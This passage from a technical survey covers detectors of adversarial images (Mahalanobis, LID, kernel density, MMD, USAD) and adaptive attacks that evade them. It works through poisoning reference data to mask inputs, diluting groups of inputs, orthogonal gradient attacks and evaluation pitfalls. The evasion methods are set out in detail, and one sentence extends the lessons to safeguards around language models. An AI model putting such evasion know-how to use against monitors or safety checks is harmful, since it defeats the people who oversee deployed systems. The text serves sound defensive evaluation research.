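DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner both search for small changes that cross the boundary between classes. LID scored 82.2% on the Carlini-Wagner attack here, though Ma and colleagues had reported 98.9% for an attack from the same family on the same dataset. Ma and colleagues used a different network and probably different attack settings, so these figures do not measure how well a detection score works in general.

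The density detector's 16.2% is worse than guessing, so it usually ranked adversarial images as more normal than real ones. Ma and colleagues saw a similar failure with a detector based on uncertainty alone, which scored 2.65% on an attack that always took 50 steps. They suggest that so many steps carry the image well past the boundary, where the network's uncertainty is lower than it is for real images.

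A detector with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate at a practical threshold. If the scores for clean and adversarial inputs are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 95.8% corresponds to catching about 55% of adversarial inputs at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUROC of 82.2% to catching about 15%.

The Mahalanobis and LID detectors were still standard points of comparison in 2023, when Karkar and colleagues compared their own detector with others. Their detector tracks how an image's features change from layer to layer. They report better results with it, though they were testing their own method. They also say that, unlike the Mahalanobis and LID detectors, it needs no statistics from the training data and has no setting to tune.

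### The feature directions that matter

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over the principal components, the directions in which the features vary independently. Each direction contributes the squared deviation along it divided by the variance along it. If the features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of one unit adds 0.01 in the first direction and 100 in the second. An input can therefore score high because of a tiny change in a direction where normal images hardly vary.

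*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) used partial distances calculated from selected components to study how unfamiliar images are detected. It found evidence that low-variance components carry information critical for detection, though this information may be of little use for classification. Euclidean distance gives these components no extra weight, which would help explain why Lee and colleagues found it less effective.

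This sensitivity may also cause false alarms. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) used LID and Mahalanobis features to build tests for groups of images. Both tests flagged groups of natural images much more often than the intended 5%. Gao, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the features' sensitivity to any perturbation.

### Why clean, fixed reference data rule out masking

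All three detectors score an input against training images that their designers assume contain no adversarial inputs. If a detector scores each input separately and never changes its reference data or threshold, masking in the classical sense cannot occur.

Masking requires another outlier whose removal would change the result. Removing other incoming inputs changes neither the score nor the threshold, and the reference data contain no outliers. The input also cannot distort the estimates by itself, the way the misplaced decimal point did in the sample of five lengths, because the detector never uses the input to calculate them. Swamping is impossible for the same reason. This conclusion follows from the definitions alone.

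A low score for an adversarial input then means only that the input lies in a region the detector accepts. For example, the many-step attack that defeated the density detector moved the images into a region the detector treated as normal, without changing the reference data.

Robust estimates would not help here, so the defender has to change what the detector measures, for instance by adding layers or using a different score.

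### How masking can return

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the training data can affect the class means and covariance that their detector uses. They gave random labels to some of the training images and found that detection stayed strong. But this doesn't test an attacker who concentrates the errors in one class, because random labels spread them across all classes.

Suppose there are C classes of equal size, and planted points with identical features make up a share ε of one class. If they lie at a displacement a from the normal mean of that class:

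1. The class mean moves by εa, so the planted points are (1 − ε)a away from it.
2. The shared covariance matrix gains ε(1 − ε)aaᵀ/C.
3. The squared distance of the planted points from their class mean therefore cannot exceed C(1 − ε)/ε, however large a is.

The networks in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments had 512 features, for which the 97.5% chi-squared cutoff is about 577. With ten classes of 5,000 images, 86 planted images (1.7% of one class and 0.17% of the training data) would be enough to keep an input with the same features as theirs below that cutoff. This is only an illustration, because Lee and colleagues choose their thresholds differently and training on the planted images would also change the features. It shows that a detector with hundreds of features can be vulnerable to very little contamination.

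Kernel density is vulnerable in a simpler way. Each planted image with the right label and the same features as the attacker's input adds 1 to that input's density. If the detector accepts any density above 5, six such images are enough to get the input accepted.

Contaminated calibration data can cause masking here too, when the threshold is set to flag a fixed share of that data. If a defender sets it to flag 5% of 1,000 supposedly clean inputs, and the 100 with the highest scores are adversarial, it will flag only 50 of those 100. The detector will then miss about half of all similar inputs later.

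A detector that adds accepted inputs to its reference data is open to the gradual attack that Kloft and Laskov analysed. Lee and colleagues' method for learning new classes could let an attacker succeed faster. It computes a mean for the new class and updates the covariance matrix, giving the new class a weight of 1/(C + 1), where C is the number of existing classes, regardless of how many examples the new class contains. If a defender mistook a handful of similar adversarial inputs for a new class, later inputs like them would lie close to its mean and pass the detector. The method assumes that the new class has been identified correctly, so the weakness depends on how the defender identifies new classes.

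Ma and colleagues specify that the neighbours of a new input must come from normal training images. If a defender took them from the incoming batch instead, an attacker could supply the neighbours. A tight cluster would give its members a high density but not necessarily a low LID, because LID ignores the scale of the distances. To get a low LID, the attacker could space the inputs evenly along a line in feature space. With k = 20, an input at the end of that line has an LID of about 1.1, however far the line is from the normal data.

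### Testing groups of inputs

Some detectors test a whole group of inputs for signs that it differs from clean data. Grosse and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity within and between two sets:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The x values come from clean data, the y values come from the group under test, and k measures similarity, often with the same bell-shaped function used in kernel density estimation. If the two sets have the same distribution, the within-set and between-set similarities balance and the result is close to zero. To set the threshold, the tester repeatedly reshuffles or resamples the data and records how large the discrepancy becomes by chance.

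On MNIST, groups of 50 adversarial images were enough for the test to detect a one-step gradient attack in all 200 trials. An attack that changed about 20 pixels required groups of 100. The test could not reliably detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel, even with 500 images. Those images had an average discrepancy of 0.100 from the training data, slightly below the 0.105 for unaltered images.

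The test cannot identify which inputs in a group are adversarial, so Grosse and colleagues also trained the network to put adversarial inputs in an extra class.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) repeated the group test with a stronger attack. On CIFAR, the test failed even with a group of 10,000 images, the entire test set. The paper concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial inputs.

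Gao and colleagues made such modifications. They compared images using features from the network's second-to-last layer as well as pixels, and tuned the similarity function to separate the two sets. They also replaced simple reshuffling with a method that allows for dependence between inputs, since an attacker may make many adversarial images from one original. For each of the six attacks, with groups of 500 CIFAR-10 images, their test had the highest power of the valid tests they compared. Power is the probability of flagging a group that contains adversarial inputs. The test also worked when the attacker and defender used different networks, the situation in which Lu and colleagues found LID ineffective.

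### Masking within a group

Group tests depend on the combined effect of the inputs, so one adversarial input can hide the effect of another. Suppose a feature of normal inputs follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the similarity function is exp(−(x − y)²/4). If every input in the group is adversarial and shifts the feature up by 1 on average, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is 0.166. If half shift it up by 1 and half down by 1, the squared MMD falls to 0.027.

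The strength of the evidence depends on the squared MMD multiplied by the group size. Removing the half that shifts the feature down would halve the group size but multiply the squared MMD by six, so the evidence would be about three times as strong. This counts as masking under the deletion test, even though the clean data remain fixed.

Reshuffling can also cause masking, because it includes the suspect inputs in the data that set the threshold. Suppose a simpler test compares the averages of 100 clean values and 20 incoming ones. Nineteen of the incoming values are 1.5 standard deviations too high, which the test would easily detect. If the attacker sets the twentieth to −100, that value will land in the incoming group in one sixth of the reshuffles, and nearly all of those will produce a larger difference than the real data. The p-value, the share of reshuffles with a difference at least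 as large as the real one, is about 17%, so the test flags nothing at the usual 5% level. MMD with a bell-shaped similarity function is much less vulnerable to one extreme value, because moving a distant point farther away barely changes its similarity to the others.

### Hiding among normal inputs

An attacker can also hide adversarial inputs among normal ones. If only a share π of the group is adversarial, the difference between the average features of the group and of clean data is multiplied by π, and the squared MMD by π². The test then needs a group about 1/π² times as large for equally strong evidence. If 50 inputs are enough when all are adversarial, about 200 are needed when half are, and about 5,000 when a tenth are.

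| Adversarial share | Group size needed | Adversarial inputs in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 20% | 1,250 | 250 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 5,000 |

These figures assume that the similarity function stays the same and that the clean set is large enough not to limit the test. A group test can miss adversarial inputs when normal inputs dilute them. This is not masking, but it may be a more practical way to evade the test, because an attacker who can spread requests over time or attack a busy service needs no control over the reference data.

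Gao and colleagues suggest using their test to check whether hired annotators have slipped adversarial images into a training set. That could help keep reference data clean, but only if a fairly large share of the images is adversarial. At a 1.7% share, as in one class of the earlier Mahalanobis example, the same rule requires a group of about 170,000 images, far more than the 5,000 in the class. A tight cluster of planted images could be easier to detect than this suggests.

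Recent work has tried to reduce the number of inputs that group tests need. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that even an MMD test using network features lost power quickly as groups became smaller. When every input in a group was adversarial, the test's power was 91% for groups of 100, 78% for groups of 50 and 59% for groups of 20. By the 1/π² rule, a group of 100 with only 20% adversarial inputs provides about as much evidence as a group of four adversarial inputs.

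USAD, a method by Zhou and colleagues, compares how widely the features spread in the two sets and how they respond when the tester adds random noise to the inputs. Against an attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range, USAD detected groups of ten almost every time, and its power exceeded that of the other methods by at least 24.8%. Zhou and colleagues also report that it outperformed existing group tests with adversarial shares from 20% to 100%. They obtained these results themselves, on standard image datasets.

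Measuring spread does not remove the problem of dilution. If V_P and V_A are the variances of clean and adversarial features, and D² is the squared MMD between the two populations (using the same similarity function), the variance of a mixed group differs from V_P by

π(V_A − V_P) + π(1 − π)D².

For small π, this difference shrinks in proportion to π instead of π². But random error in an estimated variance also falls more slowly as the group grows, so the required group size still increases roughly as 1/π². The two terms can cancel if the adversarial inputs are more tightly bunched than the clean ones, though the measure based on random noise might still detect such a group.

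USAD can also flag groups that contain no adversarial inputs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects differences from the clean data whatever their cause, so a harmless change in the incoming images can trigger it. They propose treating an alarm as a reason to inspect the inputs or turn on other defences.

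## Adaptive attacks that optimise against the detector

Most detection rates in the previous section come from tests in which the attacker ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker also optimises against the detector's score, and the same detector may then catch almost nothing.

### The attacker's problem

Write f for the classifier, g for the detector's score and τ for its threshold. Starting from a normal image x, the attacker needs an altered image x′ that meets three conditions at once:

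- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so that the change stays within an allowed size.
- f(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class. In a targeted attack the attacker picks t in advance. In an untargeted attack any wrong class will do, which is easier.
- g(x′) ≤ τ, so that the detector lets the image through.

Researchers usually measure the change either as the Euclidean distance between the two images or as the largest change to any one pixel. A common limit on single-pixel changes is 8/255 of the pixel's range, or about 0.031.

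Without a detector, the attacker needs only one loss, L, which is low when the classifier chooses t. The search moves the image in small steps against the gradient of L, the direction that lowers L fastest, and keeps the total change within ε. A detector adds another condition, and the usual way to handle it is to add its score to the loss:

L(x′) + λ g(x′)

The weight λ sets how much the detector counts relative to the classifier. An attack can fail even when the total loss is low, because the detector's score g may be far below its threshold while the classifier is still right. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this "perturbation waste", because the attack has used part of the allowed change to improve a score that was already good enough.

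The two gradients can also conflict. If the angle between them is more than 90°, the step that lowers L fastest also raises g. A small step on the combined loss then improves both only if λ lies in a limited range. With A and B for the lengths of the gradients of L and g, and c for the cosine of the angle between them, the range is

|c|A/B < λ < A/(|c|B).

At an angle of 120°, the highest workable weight is four times the lowest. At 170°, it is only 3% higher. The range also moves whenever A/B changes, which can happen within a single search. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the gradient of the most common classifier loss can be as large as 1 when the two leading classes are almost tied and 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident. If the detector's gradient stays the same size, a weight that suits one stage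 of the search can be wrong by a factor of 100,000 at another.

An attack with a badly chosen weight fails, and that failure is easy to mistake for evidence that the detector is strong. Much of the disagreement between detector designers and their critics comes from this mistake.

### How much the attacker knows

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* distinguishes three levels of knowledge:

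- An attacker with no knowledge of the detector attacks the classifier as if it were unprotected.
- An attacker with partial knowledge knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but lacks its parameters and the exact training data.
- An attacker with full knowledge has the parameters as well, and can compute the detector's score and gradient for any image.

Attacks with partial or full knowledge are adaptive. An attacker with partial knowledge can train a copy of the system on similar data and attack the copy, because adversarial inputs tend to work on more than one network.

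The three levels of attacker knowledge are ordered, so a tester doesn't always need to test all of them. A better-informed attacker can use any attack that succeeds with no knowledge, and if the attack with full knowledge fails, the one with partial knowledge should fail too. The partial-knowledge test is useful only when the detector catches the unaware attacker but misses the fully informed one, because it then shows whether keeping the parameters secret would have helped.

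### Ten detectors tested in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, using targeted attacks and measuring changes by Euclidean distance. The classifiers they attacked were 99.4% accurate on the MNIST digits and 91.5% accurate on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Without a detector, the attack needed an average change of 2.05 on the digits. The last column of the table shows how much each detector increased that average, if they measured it.

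| What the detector relies on | Attacker with no knowledge | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial images | 98.5% detected on digits | Always succeeded; change of 2.26 on digits |
| A second network that reads the image | 98% detected on digits | Always succeeded; change of 2.31 on digits |
| A second network that reads inner layers | 81% detected on photographs, with 28% false positives | Succeeded; change up 34% on photographs |
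| Minor principal components of the pixels | Detected on digits, not on photographs | Succeeded |
| A classifier limited to the main components | Not tested | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | 62% detected on digits, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Missed a group of 100 digits | Not needed |
| Kernel density | Detected on digits, not on photographs | Succeeded; change of 3.81 on digits |
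| Uncertainty when parts of the network are off | 75% detected on digits, 95% on photographs | 98% success; change of 3.68 on digits |
| Blurring the image first | 80% of weakly adversarial digits lost their effect | No larger change needed |

Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their designers believed, even against attacks that made no attempt to evade them. The designers had mostly tested with weaker attacks. The detector network that takes inner layers as input caught 99% of images from simple attacks, but against the stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of normal images.

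Detectors that used a second neural network did worst against attackers with full knowledge. This is not very surprising, because an attacker who can fool one network by following its gradient can usually fool two. On photographs, the first two detectors in the table were poor even without an adaptive attack, flagging 40% of normal images when they caught 70% of adversarial ones.

### What held only on simple images

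Two detectors appeared to work well on digits but failed completely on photographs. One of them examines the minor principal components of the pixels, the directions in which normal images vary least. Adversarial digits stood out clearly on these components, and Carlini and Wagner traced this to the way MNIST was made. Its creators centred each digit in a larger frame, so the border pixels are nearly always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components, which mostly describe those pixels, contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance.

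The detector worked on this dataset because ordinary attacks slightly brighten some border pixels, which normally vary so little that even a small change is an enormous deviation. An attacker can avoid this deviation by leaving the border unchanged. Photographs have no such border, and adversarial and normal photographs did not differ detectably in these components.

Kernel density failed on photographs for a different reason. In 80% of cases, the adversarial photograph had a higher density than the original, so a rule that flags low density would tend to flag the original instead. This fits Lee and colleagues' later finding that density did little better than guessing against the same attack. Density had some effect on digits, where the attacker needed a change of 3.81 instead of 2.05, large enough for people to start noticing.

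### A failed attempt against randomness

Carlini and Wagner's first full-knowledge attack on the uncertainty detector combined the classifier and the uncertainty measure into one function, as they had done successfully with other detectors. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images.

They looked for the cause of the 60% figure instead of reporting it as the detector's strength, and found that the uncertainty measure varied too much in size for any single weight to work. They replaced it with the simpler aim of making many copies of the network, each with different random parts switched off, agree on the wrong class. When the copies all agree, the uncertainty is automatically low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

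The detector still made the attacker's task harder. On photographs, the attacker had to change the image about five times as much as before, although the change remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and they thought randomness was the most promising direction for later work. They also describe the detector's effect on digits as the largest of any defence they evaluated, but their figure for kernel density is slightly larger.

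Secrecy added little protection to the detectors tested against attackers with partial knowledge. Against the classifier with an extra class, an attacker who trained a copy on separate data succeeded 98% of the time and had to change the input only 4% more than in the same attack on an unprotected classifier. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker who had 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, did as well as one with full knowledge.

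### Why designers' own adaptive tests fell short

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence designers who tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including five that detect or reject suspicious inputs, and defeated or substantially weakened all thirteen.

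| Detector | Designers' result | Result of Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Checks whether class scores are stable under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected, and the classifier always wrong |
| Generative classifier that rejects unusual outputs | Some accuracy left even under very large changes | 100% attack success on photographs, 90% on digits |
| Compares transcripts of part and all of a speech recording | Attack sometimes failed with no limit on the change | 100% attack success |
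| One specially trained detector per class, in two versions | 30% and 55% accuracy under attack | 11% and 37% accuracy under attack |
| Checks both stability under noise and distance from the class boundary | At one setting, attacks succeeded 8.5% to 32% of the time | No accuracy left and nothing detected |

The noise test in the first row works because adversarial images usually show one of two signs. Attacks that minimise the change to an image stop just past the boundary between classes, where a little noise can move the image back across. Attacks that use the whole allowed change move the image so far that the classifier becomes abnormally confident. The designers' adaptive attack made images that resisted noise but still maximised confidence, so it removed only the first sign.

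Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed to match the class scores of an ordinary image from another class. An image with such scores is neither too close to the decision boundary nor classified with too much confidence. This alone cut the detection rate to between 10% and 17%, and also accounting for the noise cut it to zero.

The same idea could defeat many of the detectors in the previous section. If an adversarial image has exactly the same features at some layer as a normal image of the wrong class, any score computed from those features and the predicted class is the same for both. Kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance at that layer would all treat the adversarial image as normal. However, a small change to an image can seldom produce an exact match, and detectors that combine several layers must be matched at every layer they use. Matching is also harder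 against classifiers trained on adversarial images, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge.

### Losses that measured the wrong thing

With one detector per class, an image passes if the detector for the classifier's chosen class accepts it. The designers' loss rewarded a high score from any wrong-class detector, even if the classifier had not chosen that class. The attack could make the "cat" detector accept an image that the classifier called a dog, which does not help the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, so that every step had the same target, and kept the best result over all the classes.

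They say a good attack loss is consistent, meaning that a better value always brings the attack closer to success. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can end at an image that fails. Tuning λ better wouldn't fix that, because the attack is optimising the wrong goal.

This detector also held up best. Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to resist their attacks, since its designers seemed to have done everything right, and it kept some accuracy under their final attack. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered the accuracy by only one more percentage point. They doubt that a much stronger attack exists, though they cannot prove it. But the version that kept 37% accuracy was still less robust than a single classifier trained on adversarial images in the standard way.

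In the last row of the table, the designers' loss had four parts but only one weight, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one part would dominate the others. They also noticed that switching between two standard losses raised the attack's success rate from 8.5% to 32%, a difference that is normally a few percentage points. This led them to inspect the code, where they found that it omitted a step that keeps the size of each move constant. The defence used the same code to estimate how far an image lies from the class boundary, so the omission probably weakened the defence as well as the test.

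The generative classifier combines three networks, four scoring terms and a separate rejection rule, which are difficult to attack all at once. Only one of the four terms mattered. An attack that targeted that term and ignored the rejection rule still evaded the rule in 80% of cases on digits and 90% on photographs. The final attack succeeded on 90% of digits, and its failures were probably due to the classifier's own randomness, since the classifier also mislabels about 10% of unaltered digits. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random choices, the attack always succeeded.

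Why the designers' own attack on the speech detector failed remains uncertain, because they did not release its code. Their loss was close to the one used in the attack that eventually worked. Their attack also had no limit on how much it could change the recording, so it should have succeeded eventually, if only by drowning out the original. With a corrected attack, the median of the largest change to any sample was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector.

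### Separating the two aims

Bryniarski and colleagues attack one condition at a time, so they don't need to choose a weight. While the classifier does not choose the target class, each step lowers L. When it does, each step lowers the detector's score instead. This version, which they call selective, wastes no perturbation on improving a condition that already holds.

Progress on one condition can undo progress on the other. When the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, the attack may swing back and forth without ever meeting both. The orthogonal version corrects this geometrically.

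The attack takes the direction that lowers L fastest and removes the part that would change the detector's score. The remaining direction is at right angles to the detector's gradient, so a small step along it barely changes the score but may still lower L, just as a walker following a contour line may get closer to a destination without climbing. When a step targets the detector's score instead, the attack removes the part of that step that would change L.

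The gain depends on the angle between the gradients. The values in the table are for two gradients of length 1 and a very small attack step of fixed length.

| Angle between gradients | Rise in the detector's score from an ordinary step, relative to step length | Progress on the classifier that an orthogonal step keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 100% |
| 120° | 0.50 | 87% |
| 150° | 0.87 | 50% |
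| 170° | 0.98 | 17% |

When the classifier's and detector's gradients are 120° apart, the attack loses little speed by avoiding changes to the detector's output. At 170° it becomes slow, and at exactly 180° no direction advances the attack without changing the detector's output. A detector whose gradient always opposed the classifier's would therefore resist this method, though another search might still evade it.

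### Results at stated false positive rates

Bryniarski and colleagues tested four detectors that no one had broken before. The honeypot defence plants weak spots in the classifier during training to attract ordinary attacks, then flags images whose features resemble those spots. Dense Layer Analysis uses a second network to examine the classifier's inner layers. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier given a transformed version of the image. The steganalysis detector examines the statistics of neighbouring pixels, a technique for finding hidden messages in pictures.

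An attack counts as successful only if the classifier assigns the image to the target class and the detector does not flag it. The table gives success rates when each pixel may change by up to 0.01 of its range, with detector thresholds that flag 5% or 50% of normal images.

| Detector | Designers' figure | Selective, 5% | Orthogonal, 5% | Selective, 50% | Orthogonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
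| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 54% |

By definition, 95% of normal images pass at the 5% setting and 50% pass at the 50% setting. The orthogonal attack's 93% against the honeypot detector at the 50% setting means that nearly all its images looked more normal than a typical normal image. (The paper's text gives a higher figure, above 99.9%, which disagrees with its table.) Against steganalysis, the attack's 54% is close to the 50% for normal images, so the detector could hardly tell attack images from normal ones.

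With the allowed change limited to 0.031, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors at the 5% setting. The paper's headline claim of no remaining accuracy and no detections fits this limit. At 0.01, Dense Layer Analysis still stopped 17% of selective attempts and 63% of orthogonal ones. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on the limit, and neither version is always better.

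Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a simplified version of the steganalysis detector. Its designers had classified images with an ensemble method that is hard to attack using gradients, and Bryniarski and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network trained on the same pixel statistics. They also left out a richer set of statistics that the designers had proposed. Their result is good evidence that the simpler statistics are not a reliable sign of tampering, but weaker evidence about the complete original system.

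### The defenders' side

Detectors' poor record doesn't show that they are useless. Several forced the attacker to make larger changes, and one kept some accuracy against a determined effort to break it. Tramèr and colleagues say that the techniques they defeated may still have some merit, but that designers would have to demonstrate it with stronger tests.

In one of the more favourable results for a defence, Karkar and colleagues report that adaptive attacks lower the detection rate of their layer-tracking detector, which they call transport-based, to 85% at worst. The attacks targeted a CIFAR-10 classifier and started from adversarial images that fooled the classifier but not the detector. The table shows the share of those images that the attacker successfully altered to fool both.

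| What the attacker could use | Classifier | Transport-based detector | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the detector flagged an image | Ordinary | 16.5% | 25.7% |
| Only whether the detector flagged an image | Regularised | 6.8% | 12.9% |
| Also which features the detector used | Regularised | 14% | Not reported |

The 85% figure applies to the regularised classifier, which was trained with a penalty on unnecessary movement of the features. The detector originally caught 98.7% of successful adversarial images on this classifier, and losing 14% of those leaves about 85%. The same calculation gives about 82% for the ordinary classifier, even though the attacker in that test knew less about the detector.

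Neither attack was close to the strongest possible. The detector makes its decision with a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Both attacks could only query the forest, up to 10,000 times. The better-informed attacker first searched for features that the forest would accept. It then searched separately for an image that would produce them, by optimising a sum of several terms with fixed weights. If no image within reach produced those features, the attack failed, even though other acceptable features might have been easier to produce.

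Karkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for random forests, or a different loss, could probably do better, but argue that combining the attack on the classifier with the attack on the forest would still be difficult. That may be true, but the difficulty resembles gradient masking. The forest blocks the easiest way to search for undetected adversarial images, but there may still be many of them. The description of the adaptive tests also gives no limit on the final change and no false positive rate, so the 85% is hard to compare with other results.

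Some of the missing tests would favour the defence. For example, Karkar and colleagues did not attack their best version, which combines two detectors and flags an image if either of them does. Under the same query attack, the transport-based detector let through roughly half to two thirds as many images as the Mahalanobis detector.

Whether 85% is good enough depends on what happens after a detection. An attacker with a 14% chance of success per image has a 78% chance of getting at least one through in ten independent attempts. If the operator blocks the attacker after the first flag, the chance stays at 14%. An imperfect detector can therefore be useful when detections have consequences, but it is much less useful when the attacker can keep trying anonymously.

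### What a sound evaluation reports

A detection rate means little unless the tester also states the threat model: how large a change the attacker may make, how that change is measured, whether the attack is targeted, and what the attacker knows. For example, raising only the limit on the size of the change, from 0.01 to 0.031, increased the orthogonal attack's success rate against Dense Layer Analysis from 37% to 100% at the 5% setting.

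The false positive rate matters just as much. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, the share of adversarial images that the detector catches when it flags 1% of normal ones. Even a 1% false positive rate can be high when adversarial images are rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches 85% of them, about 8% of the images it flags are adversarial at a false positive rate of 1%, and fewer than 2% are at 5%.

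Attack success should be measured by counting the images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. Suppose that 60 of 100 altered images fool the classifier and 70 pass the detector. The number that do both could be anything from 30 to 60. Multiplying the two rates gives 42, which is right only if the outcomes are independent, and conflicting gradients are a good reason to think they aren't. Counting every altered image, including those the classifier still gets right, can also mislead, because a detector may score well by catching attacks that would have failed anyway.

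A tester also needs to check that the attack was working. The cases that Tramèr and colleagues examined, which include defences other than detectors, provide several warning signs:

- The classifier stays accurate under absurdly large changes. One defence reported nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel could change by half its range. That is enough to turn every image the same shade of grey, so with ten equally common classes the true figure cannot exceed 10%. The cause was a numerically unstable calculation that spoiled the gradients.
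- Longer searches keep helping. One defence's reported accuracy of 48% fell to 26% with larger steps, and then to 10% with 250 steps instead of 10.
- Knowledge of the defence hardly helps. One team's adaptive attack left 57% accuracy, not far below the 63% left by an attack that ignored the defence. A corrected attack left 44%, almost the same as with no defence.
- Gradients jump about from one point to the next. One defence did this deliberately and claimed 50% accuracy for its strongest version. Averaging the gradient over many nearby points reduced that to 0.16%.

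The first and last of these signs point to gradient masking. The others can also come from an attack that stopped too early or aimed at the wrong thing. Any of them is a reason not to trust the reported figure yet, though none proves that the defence is weak. A defence that shows none of these signs may still be weak.

Carlini and Wagner also ask designers to test on more than digits and to release their code. Seven of the ten detectors they examined had no released code. Every defence that Tramèr and colleagues chose in 2020 had code available publicly or on request. Access to code makes mistakes easier to find, such as the missing step in one designer's attack.

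No standard attack can replace this work, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the best automated tool of the time could not be applied directly to many detectors. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against using their own method without checking that it suits the defence. The same standards make sense for the safeguards around deployed language models, which also have to withstand people who adapt to them.

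### The position since then

The three critical evaluations cover nineteen detectors, all from before 2022, not counting the eight other defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. Many of the detectors were chosen because they looked promising or illustrated a particular idea, so they are not a random sample. Even so, attackers evaded nearly all of them almost completely at the larger limits, often without new techniques.

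Zhou and colleagues' group test, USAD, dates from 2026, and in the same year Yang, Lie and Papernot studied evasion of the drift detectors that monitor malware classifiers. Results from 2017 to 2021 don't establish how well these newer systems work, because each successful attack had to suit its target. But they give good reason to doubt a high detection rate until someone other than the designers has tried hard to defeat the detector.

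## The proven link between detecting and classifying adversarial inputs

An attack that defeats one detector may not work on the next. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gave a way to check a detector's claimed robustness without attacking it. He proved that a detector that withstands changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and withstands changes of size ε/2. A strong claim about a detector therefore implies one about a classifier, which is easier to judge because researchers know much more about how robust classifiers can be.

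Tramèr imagines two defences for CIFAR-10. The first is a classifier claimed to have 90% accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255. The second may reject inputs, and is claimed to have 90% accuracy at 8/255. Researchers would doubt the first claim, because the best comparable classifier at the time reached about 79%. The second claim implies the first if computing time doesn't matter, even though it sounds more believable.

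### Robust error with and without rejection

Let x be a normal input with true class y, and let d measure the distance between inputs. The robust error of a classifier f at distance ε is the share of normal inputs for which some altered version within that distance gets a wrong label:

R(ε) = P( f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε )

A detector here means the whole system, a classifier that can also answer "reject". Its robust error is

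R_det(ε) = P( f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor "reject" for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε )

Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, but rejecting an altered one does not, so a detector that rejects everything has a robust error of 100%. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust error. Like breakdown points, both definitions assume the worst case.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the new classifier works as follows:

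1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on a normal input x, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂.

- If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
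- If the detector rejects x̂, the search has at least one input to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
- The search may find some other accepted input, x′. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector labels every input it accepts within ε of x correctly, so the label of x′ is also correct.

The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input where the detector is robust at ε, so its robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. Its error on unaltered inputs is also no higher than the detector's.

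For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, with a normal input of class A at 0, one of class B at 6, and ε equal to 4. The detector labels inputs from −1 to 1 as A and inputs from 5 to 7 as B, and rejects everything else. Moving either normal input by up to 4 never gives it the wrong label, so the detector is robust on both.

If an attacker moves the 0 to 2, the detector rejects it. The classifier searches from 0 to 4, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and correctly answers A. If the attacker moves the 0 to 3, the detector can still safely reject it, but the classifier searches from 1 to 5 and finds both an A and a B. No classifier could be right every time, because an attacker could also have reached 3 by moving the 6. This is why the classifier's distance is only half the detector's.

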